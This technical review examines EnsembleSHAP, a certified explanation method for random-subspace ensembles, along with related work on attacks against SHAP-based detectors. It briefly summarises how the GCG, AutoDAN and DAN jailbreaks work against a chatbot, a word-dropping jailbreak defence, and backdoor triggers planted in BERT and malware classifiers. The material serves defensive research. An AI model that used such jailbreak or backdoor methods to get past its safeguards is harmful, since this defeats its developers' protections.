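EnsembleSHAP is meant to guarantee that if an attacker changes a classifier's label by altering a few features, some of those features will rank among the most important in the explanation. Wang and Jia, who published it in March 2026, call this the first provable robustness against explanation-preserving attacks. The pixel certificates described earlier instead keep an explanation the same under attack. EnsembleSHAP's guarantee applies only to classifiers built with the random subspace method, and the proof has gaps when there are more than two labels or more than one altered feature.

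### Voting on random subsets

The random subspace method dates from 1998, when it was a way to improve decision trees. It runs one classifier, the base model, on many random parts of the same input:

1. Choose k of the d features at random and hide the rest. In a text, a mask symbol replaces each hidden word.
2. Let the base model label what remains.
3. Repeat this N times, often 1,000 or more, and output the label with the most votes.

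Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, showed that this vote can certify a label. An altered feature can change only the votes of subsets that contain it. If an attacker alters T features, the share of subsets that contain at least one of them is

1 − C(d − T, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With d = 100 and k = 20, one altered feature touches 20% of the subsets, two touch about 36%, and three touch about 49%. Suppose that 90% of the subsets vote for a label. An attacker who alters two features can reduce that share to 54% at worst, so the label survives. With three altered features, the share could fall to 41%.

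Hiding more features strengthens the certificate but gives the base model less information. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi got about 32% accuracy when each subset kept 5 pixels and 97% when it kept 45. With 45 pixels, they certified more than half of the images against any change to 8 pixels.

For text, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certified more than half of the AG News articles against changes to any five words, and more than half of the SST-2 film reviews against changes to any two. In *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 90% of the words in AG News articles instead of 40% raised the median certificate from one word to five but lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to systems that rank texts.

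### The score

EnsembleSHAP explains the vote using the votes themselves. Feature i's score for the winning label is

αᵢ = (1/k) × P(a random subset contains i and votes for the winning label)

Each subset that votes for the winning label adds one unit of credit, which is divided equally among its k features. A feature gets the most credit if it is in every one of these subsets and in none of the others.

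Suppose an email has four features, and the classifier labels a subset of three features "spam" only if it contains feature 1. Three of the four possible subsets contain it, so "spam" wins with a vote share of 0.75. Feature 1 is in all three winning subsets, so its score is 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.25. Each of the other features is in two of them, so its score is 1/3 × 2/4, or about 0.167. The four scores add up to the vote share of 0.75.

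This sum always equals the winning label's vote share, which is Wang and Jia's version of local accuracy. EnsembleSHAP also keeps symmetry, so interchangeable features get equal scores, and it ranks features in the same order as their Shapley values. It drops two other Shapley properties:

- **Dummy.** A feature that has no effect should get zero. If all four subsets in the example voted "spam" whatever they contained, each feature would still score 0.25.
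- **Linearity.** Adding two value functions should add their attributions. Wang and Jia leave this out because it does not apply in a straightforward way to an ensemble of votes.

These Shapley values are for the ensemble's vote share, not the base model's output. To define them, Wang and Jia assume that the base model guesses at random when a coalition has fewer than k features. In the email example, this gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 0.3125 and each of the others about −0.021. EnsembleSHAP ranks the features in the same order, but the Shapley values make the three features that the base model ignores look far less important. EnsembleSHAP scores can't be negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the label.

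The rankings agree because the total number of winning subsets is fixed. If one feature is in more of them than another, fewer of them leave it out, so adding it to a coalition raises the vote share more on average. This is true for every coalition size that affects the result. It is also true of leave-one-out, a much simpler method, which therefore gives the same ranking as the full Shapley calculation for this kind of ensemble.

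EnsembleSHAP's main practical advantage is speed. A direct Shapley estimate might take a million runs of the base model, from 1,000 queries to the ensemble with 1,000 runs each. EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes that produced the label and adds about 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text. In a small sample, some features appear in more subsets than others by chance, so the estimate divides each feature's score by the number of subsets it appeared in.

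### How the certificate works

An attack that flips the label tends to raise the scores of the altered features, because every vote it changes comes from a subset containing at least one of those features.

Suppose a file has 100 features, each subset keeps 20, and the vote is 60% "malicious" to 40% "harmless". Every feature starts with the same score for "harmless", 0.4/100 = 0.004. An attacker alters one feature and flips the label.

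- The attacker must win over at least 10% of all subsets, and all of these contain the altered feature. Its score for "harmless" therefore rises by at least 0.10/20 = 0.005, to 0.009 or more.
- Any other feature shares only 3.8% of all subsets with the altered one. Its score can rise by at most 0.038/20 = 0.0019, to about 0.0059.

The altered feature must therefore rank first in the explanation of the new label, whatever value the attacker gives it.

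The result is weaker when the starting scores are uneven. If the altered feature started at 0.002 and an unaltered one at 0.006, they could end at 0.007 and 0.0079, and the unaltered one would rank higher. The explanation may then have to list several features to guarantee that the altered one is included.

Wang and Jia state the general guarantee in terms of T, the maximum number of features the attacker may alter, and e, the number of top-ranked features that the explanation reports. The *certified detection size*, r, is the largest number of altered features guaranteed to be among the top e after any permitted attack that changes the label. The certified detection rate is r/T. If an attacker may alter five features and at least four are guaranteed to appear in the list, the rate is 80%.

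The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that fewer than r altered features are in the top e. Then at least T − r + 1 altered features rank no higher than at least e − r + 1 unaltered ones.
2. To flip the label, the attacker has to close the gap between the two labels' vote shares. According to the proof, this raises the altered features' combined score for the new label by at least gap/(2k).
3. An unaltered feature's score can rise only through subsets that it shares with an altered one, which limits how high it can go.
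4. If the lowest possible score for the altered features is still above the highest possible score for the unaltered ones, the supposition in step 1 is false.

The defender sees only a sample of the subsets, so the procedure replaces each exact vote share and score with a statistical bound. The bounds in the experiments hold with 99% confidence.

### Where the proof falls short

The argument works for two labels and one altered feature. Outside that case, step 2 can fail.

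With three or more labels, a label can win without gaining any votes. Suppose labels A, B and C have 45%, 40% and 15% of the votes. If an attacker moves 6% of the votes from A to C, the shares become 39%, 40% and 21%, and B wins. No subset has switched to B, so the altered features' scores for B may not have risen.

Altering several features causes a different problem, even with two labels. A subset that contains two altered features counts once in the vote but twice in their combined score. Suppose the attacker alters two features in the 60–40 example. This switches 12% of all subsets to the attacker's label, each containing one altered feature, but switches another 1.5%, which contain both, away from it, perhaps because the two changes cancel out. The net gain is 10.5%, which is enough to flip the label. The combined score rises by only (0.12 − 2 × 0.015)/20 = 0.0045, while the proof assumes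 a rise of at least 0.005.

The shortfall in this example is small, and a corrected proof might give only slightly lower rates when T is small. Most malware and spam filters have two labels, so the first problem would not affect them. But for now the certificate is fully proved only for one altered feature and two labels, and most of the published rates are for other cases.

### How much can it certify?

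On the text datasets, Wang and Jia found that the certified detection rate rises when the explanation reports more features and falls when the attacker can alter more words. It also rises with the number of sampled subsets, N, because more votes give tighter statistical bounds. They used 10,000 subsets for certification, ten times as many as in their other tests on these datasets. Hiding a larger share of the words also raises the rate, since each altered word then affects fewer subsets.

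EnsembleSHAP was also tested on images, with each image divided into patches and each patch treated as a feature. Each subset hid 95% of the patches, and the explanation reported the top 5%.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Certified rate, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

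These datasets have 10 or 100 labels, so the first gap in the proof affects every certified rate in the table.

The rates also seem to include inputs whose label no permitted attack could change. If the vote is 95% to 5% and one altered feature is in only 20% of the subsets, the label can't flip. The certificate's formula still returns a rate of 100% for that input, because the large gap in votes makes step 2's bound very high. Wang and Jia average over the whole test set and give no separate rate for inputs whose label an attacker could flip. That rate would be a better measure of how well the explanation performs when the ensemble fails.

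### Tests on altered text

For the text experiments, Wang and Jia trained the language model BERT on partly masked text and built an ensemble that hid 80% of the words. They used 200 test texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, AG News and IMDb, which contains longer film reviews. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, altered an average of 2.5 words per text on SST-2, 11 on AG News and 14 on IMDb. It succeeded on 92% of the SST-2 texts, 87.5% of the AG News texts and 56% of the IMDb texts.

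One test measured the percentage of cases in which removing the 10% of words with the highest scores changed the ensemble's label. A good explanation should identify words that the label depends on, so a higher percentage is better.

| Dataset | Unaltered text, EnsembleSHAP | Unaltered text, Shapley | Altered text, EnsembleSHAP | Altered text, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.5% | 32% | 68% | 60% |
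| IMDb | 60% | 30% | 98% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 17.5% | 15% | 90.5% | 85% |

EnsembleSHAP did better throughout, but the comparison favours it. To save computation, Wang and Jia applied Shapley values and LIME to the base model, then judged them by how well they explained the ensemble. A word that affects BERT's output on the whole text can have much less effect when the input is a random fifth of that text.

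The Shapley estimates were also limited to 1,000 model runs. They came from random orderings of the words, and each ordering takes about one run per word. A 250-word review would reach the limit after four orderings, which may help explain why Shapley values did so much worse on unaltered IMDb reviews than on the shorter SST-2 texts.

The gap was smaller against some other methods. On unaltered SST-2 texts, removing the top 20% of words changed the label 68% of the time with EnsembleSHAP, 68% with a newer method called ContextCite, and 66% with KernelSHAP. On IMDb, the figures were 70%, 60% and 28%. These other methods also explained the base model.

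A more relevant test for evasion is whether the top-ranked words include the ones the attacker changed. For texts that the ensemble misclassified, the first three rows of the next table show the share of TextFooler's replacements that ranked in the top 10. The last three rows come from tests on a chatbot.

| Test | Words to find | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, top 10 | Replaced words | 84% | 86% | 57% |
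| IMDb, top 10 | Replaced words | 29% | 24% | 6% |
| AG News, top 10 | Replaced words | 53% | 52% | 26% |
| GCG jailbreak, top 20 | Harmful request | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| AutoDAN jailbreak, top 20 | Harmful request | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| DAN jailbreak, top 20 | Harmful request | 52% | 26% | 49% |

Ordinary Shapley values did slightly better than EnsembleSHAP on SST-2 and almost as well on AG News. The IMDb figures are low partly because a list of 10 words can't include all 14 replacements in a typical altered review. Even so, only about a third of the words in EnsembleSHAP's IMDb lists were replacements.

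EnsembleSHAP had a clearer advantage in a backdoor test on IMDb. The attacker had trained the model to react to the meaningless word "cf" and inserted it three times in each review. EnsembleSHAP placed 93% of these triggers in the top 10, compared with 61% for Shapley values.

TextFooler is designed only to change the label. None of these experiments included an attacker who also tried to keep the altered words out of the top 10, so the only evidence that EnsembleSHAP resists explanation-preserving attacks is the certificate.

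### Tests on jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt tries to make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence based on the observation that such prompts often stop working when some of their words are missing. If the chatbot doesn't refuse a prompt, the defence makes many copies of it, each with a random part removed, and rejects the original if the chatbot refuses more than a set share of the copies.

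The threshold is low, but it can't be zero because dropping words can also make an innocent question unanswerable. "Do you like apples?" might become "Do you apples?", and the chatbot's reply that it can't answer would count as a refusal.

Wang and Jia applied this defence to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023. They made 500 versions of each prompt, dropped 40% of the words from each version, and rejected the prompt if the chatbot refused more than 10% of the versions. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 1% for GCG, which adds an optimized string of text to the request, and to 10% for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts automatically. The rate was still 32% for DAN, which tells the chatbot to play a character without restrictions.

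In the table above, LIME did slightly better than EnsembleSHAP on GCG and worse on the other two. These results are little evidence about evasion, because Wang and Jia included only prompts that the defence had classified as harmful. They tested whether the explanation could find the harmful request in a failed attack, but not whether it could find the attacker's additions in a successful one. The certificate doesn't directly apply here, since it assumes that the label with the most votes wins, and this defence can reject a prompt when only 11% of the votes are for "harmful".

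### Altered features and unaltered inputs

The guarantee is useful only if the attacker alters a small share of the features. If a network flow has 39 features, as in the fingerprint detector described earlier, and each subset keeps 8 of them, one altered feature appears in about 21% of the subsets. With five altered features, about 70% of the subsets contain at least one. Most subsets that contain an unaltered feature then also contain an altered one, so the unaltered features' scores can rise a lot too.

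A defender also has to run the random subspace ensemble, because EnsembleSHAP can't explain an existing malware classifier that runs once per file. The base model has to work on inputs that are mostly hidden. With 80% of the words hidden, the ensemble was 79% accurate on SST-2 before any attack.

The main limitation for a detector is that the guarantee applies only if the label has changed. An analyst who receives a file labelled harmless doesn't know whether an attacker changed its label, and unaltered files have top-ranked features too. EnsembleSHAP can therefore help locate an attacker's changes only once there is some other reason to suspect an attack.

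A defender could use the removal test as a detector by deleting the top 10% of words and raising an alarm if the label changes. On AG News, this would flag 90.5% of the altered texts but also 17.5% of the unaltered ones. On IMDb, it would flag 60% of unaltered reviews.

Part of the difference between altered and unaltered texts probably arises because TextFooler stops replacing words once the label changes, which tends to leave the new label with a narrow majority that is easy to overturn. The narrow majority would be visible in the vote share without any explanation, and an attacker could avoid it by replacing a few more words.

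## Does hardening the explanation reduce evasion?

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would compare attacks on a detector that uses ordinary SHAP values with attacks on the same detector using hardened ones. Three studies come close, testing attacks that change an image's label while trying to keep its explanation looking normal. However, they use attribution methods other than SHAP, and two never run a detector.

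### MeTFA

Yuyou Gan, Yuhao Mao and colleagues developed MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution) in *Is your explanation stable?*. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Make 10 copies of the input with random noise, and compute an attribution for each.
2. For each feature, count how many of the 10 scores are above a threshold. If at least nine are, mark the feature as important. If the true median were exactly at the threshold, this would happen only 1.1% of the time. Eight or more would happen 5.5% of the time, just over the 5% limit.
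3. To get a smoothed score instead of a yes-or-no answer, discard the extreme scores and average the rest. By the paper's formula, this drops the lowest score and the two highest.

Most of MeTFA's added stability comes from averaging rather than from its statistical test. With 10 copies, MeTFA cut the variation in gradient attributions by more than half, but this variation was only 5–6% lower than with SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average.

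Gan and colleagues attacked the smoothed scores on 100 ImageNet photographs. For two explainers, CAM and MASK, they used ADV², Zhang and colleagues' joint attack. It first changes the label, then adjusts the image until its explanation resembles that of the original. MASK searches for a small region that the prediction depends on. The attack on a third explainer, LRP, didn't change the label, so it wasn't an evasion attack.

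The table shows the average difference per pixel between the explanation the attacker wanted and the one the defender saw. Higher numbers are better for the defender. The informed attacker knew MeTFA's settings and also tried to control the smoothed explanation.

| Explainer | No smoothing | MeTFA, unaware attacker | MeTFA, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
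| LRP (label unchanged) | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |

MeTFA tripled the difference for CAM, but the informed attacker undid 58% of that increase. For MASK, MeTFA made little difference against either attacker.

It isn't clear that a detector would catch more of these images, because smoothing also changes the explanations of clean images, and Gan and colleagues don't report by how much. If smoothing alone moved clean CAM explanations by 0.17, an attacked image at 0.171 might look ordinary.

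The informed attack could also have been stronger. It tried to control both the smoothed and unsmoothed explanations, although the defender would look only at the smoothed one. It aimed to match the original photograph's unsmoothed explanation, but matching the smoothed version would have hidden the attack better.

Gan and colleagues left out explainers that rely on sampling, such as LIME and RISE, because existing attacks need a gradient that links the image to its explanation. KernelSHAP also relies on sampling, but sampling doesn't protect it, because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of model outputs. An attacker who can compute a neural network's gradients can therefore also compute the gradients of its SHAP values.

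### Training an explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues tried almost the opposite of smoothing. They worked with RTS, an explainer that is itself a trained neural network, and added this term to its training loss:

−‖g(x) − g(A(x))‖₁

Here g is the explainer and A(x) is the image after an ADV² attack. Training minimises the loss, which pushes the two explanations apart.

The retrained explainer produced visibly different explanations for attacked images, while its explanations of clean images hardly changed. This is close to what a detector needs, but Zhang and colleagues compared the explanations directly and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. The method also requires a trainable explainer. The Shapley formula has nothing to train, although some versions of conditional SHAP use a trained model to supply the coalition values.

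### X-Ensemble

In *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a detector called X-Ensemble. It computes four attributions for each image: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. A separate neural network checks each attribution for signs of an attack, and a fifth checks the image itself. A random forest combines the five outputs. If it flags the image, X-Ensemble adds random noise to some of the most important pixels and classifies the result.

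The fifth network uses only the image, which makes it a control that most studies of explanation-based detectors lack. Against unaware attackers on CIFAR-10, it detected FGSM and PGD with AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00, but its AUC was only 0.83 for DeepFool and 0.86 for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack. The full detector reached 0.98 for both, so the attributions added useful information about some attacks.

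For the detector-aware test, Wang and colleagues combined the classifier and the detectors into a single function. The attack then searched for an image that the classifier would give a chosen wrong label and that every detector in the function would judge "clean". They left out the LRP detector because its gradients were unavailable. The table shows how often X-Ensemble's final label was correct. DDN is another attack that looks for changes with a small Euclidean length.

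| Dataset | Attack | Unaware attacker | Detector-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 89% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 86% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DDN | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 62% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 74% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 71% | 71% |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | PGD | 73% | 72% |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | Carlini–Wagner | 79% | 83% |
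| ImageNet (20 classes) | DDN | 79% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of finding one change that fools the classifier and all the detector networks at once. That may be part of the reason, but I think a weak attack is the more important one.

The detector-aware attack did worse than the unaware attack in three of the nine comparisons, even though an attacker who knows about the detector can always fall back on the unaware attack.

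Attacks on single detector networks support the same conclusion. They succeeded 98% of the time against networks given the image or the integrated gradients, but only 63–69% of the time against those given plain gradients or guided backpropagation. A ReLU network's plain gradient changes only at kinks, so the attack has no slope to follow. ZOO failed against XGBoost for a similar reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own attacks on explanations by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

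A stronger test would use softplus, approximate the missing LRP gradients and start the search from many points. It would also let the attacker fool only as many networks as the random forest requires, instead of all of them.

### The comparison that would answer the question

A direct test would start with one classifier and give it a plain SHAP detector, then a hardened one. It would also include an adversarially trained classifier with no explanation check, because a defender could choose that instead. Each defence would face both an unaware attacker and a detector-aware one, under the following conditions:

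- **Attack limit.** Every attacker can make the same changes, and the altered inputs have to be valid.
- **False alarms.** Each defence wrongly blocks or flags the same share of harmless inputs, such as 1%. For the adversarially trained classifier, this means adjusting its decision threshold.
- **Computation.** Each defence gets the same number of model runs per input. If hardened SHAP needs 20,000 runs, the alternative could spend them on smoothing the classifier.
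- **Attack design.** Researchers develop a new attack for each defence. An attack built for plain SHAP might fail against hardened SHAP merely because it doesn't fit.

The main result would be the evasion rate, the share of malicious inputs for which the attacker finds at least one version that gets a harmless label and raises no alarm. If an attacker gets one attempt per file, fools the classifier on 90% of files and triggers the detector on 80% of those, the evasion rate is 18%. The sample also has to be large enough, because with 100 inputs, as in the MeTFA experiment, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

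Adversarial training would also be worth testing together with a SHAP detector, since robust labels don't guarantee robust explanations. When Chen, Huang and colleagues strengthened adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%. An attack on the explanation still closed 38% of the distance to its target, compared with 40% before the change.

Existing studies cover only parts of this comparison:

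| Defence | Unaware attacker | Detector-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SHAP | Fidel and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | No test |
| Hardened SHAP | Wang and Jia located altered words but ran no detector | Wang and Jia's certificate, but no attack |
| Other attributions, plain | Yang and colleagues; Bhusal and colleagues | PASA's AUC fell to 0.69; AmI caught nothing |
| Other attributions, hardened or combined | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, with a weak attack; MeTFA, with no detector |
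| Adversarial training only | Wang and colleagues | Boopathy and colleagues; Chen, Huang and colleagues, but not beside a SHAP detector |

More recent work hasn't filled the gap for SHAP. *GraphRectify* (October 2026) includes detector-aware attacks, but they target a detector that uses the network's internal representations instead of attributions. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) works on radio signals. After a separate network has detected an attack, it uses SHAP to find and remove the data points that caused the damage. This defence assumes that incoming signals have undergone the same attack as the labelled examples, but a detector-aware attacker could easily use a different one.

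### The cost at traffic volume

In the earlier KernelSHAP example, one explanation took 200,000 model runs. With MeTFA's 10 copies, explaining every flow on a network with a million flows a day would take about 23 million runs per second. Using a single fixed baseline instead of 100 background rows would reduce this to about 230,000.

The defender can't save much computation by explaining only the flows that the classifier labels malicious. The classifier labels a successful evader's flow benign, as it does most ordinary traffic, so the detector has to check nearly every flow. A lightweight first filter could reduce the load, but any attack that gets past it skips the hardened check.

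### Do published explanations help attackers?

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, and a stable, accurate explanation shows an attacker which features matter. Ordinary KernelSHAP values contain some sampling noise, which partly obscures this information. SHAP values also sum to the model's score minus a base value. If the base value is constant, anyone who adds up the SHAP values learns the score up to that constant, even if the service otherwise publishes only a label.

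*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack on a malware classifier trained partly on files its users submit. The attacker requests explanations for many files and adds up the SHAP values to find the features that most strongly suggest a file is harmless. The attacker then submits harmless files containing a chosen combination of these features, which becomes a backdoor trigger once the classifier trains on these files.

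XRAND protects the k features that most strongly suggest a harmless file by changing their order before the service releases an explanation:

1. Add up the SHAP values over the defender's own data and rank the features.
2. Keep each of the top k features in place with probability e^β / (e^β + τ − 1). Otherwise, swap it with one of the next τ features, favouring swaps that do little harm to the explanation.
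3. For each new file, adjust the SHAP values to fit the altered ranking while keeping the explanation as close as possible to the model's behaviour.

The defender randomizes the ranking only once, so an attacker can't average the noise away by repeating a query. A privacy budget ε limits β, and a smaller budget means more swaps. With k = 10, τ = 50 and a total budget of 10 divided equally, each top feature keeps its place at most about 5% of the time. With a total budget of 100, that could rise to 99.8%.

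XRAND with a budget of 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 77.8% to 10.2% on a LightGBM classifier when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The longer version of the paper, *XRand* (2022), also reports success rates of 9.6% on PDF files and 7% on Android apps, with a budget of 10.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the altered explanations were about as faithful as ordinary SHAP values, but their test was probably too coarse to show the loss of faithfulness. They erased the top 20% of features, about 470 of 2,351, and measured how much the prediction changed. XRAND moves features around within roughly the top 60, so the test would erase most of them either way. An analyst who reads only the first ten could still see a very different list.

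XRAND's experiments involved poisoned training data, so they don't show how well it would prevent evasion. SHAP values can guide an evasion attack. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) used them to alter images and found that the attack caused errors more reliably than FGSM, particularly when the model's gradients were hidden. The attacker had full access to the model and could compute exact explanations, so adding noise to the published ones would have made no difference. An attacker who can see only a model's scores can also estimate SHAP values with KernelSHAP, though this takes many queries.

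XRAND is therefore most useful when outsiders can see explanations but not scores. A detector can work without showing outsiders either, so a defender with no other reason to publish explanations can keep them private.
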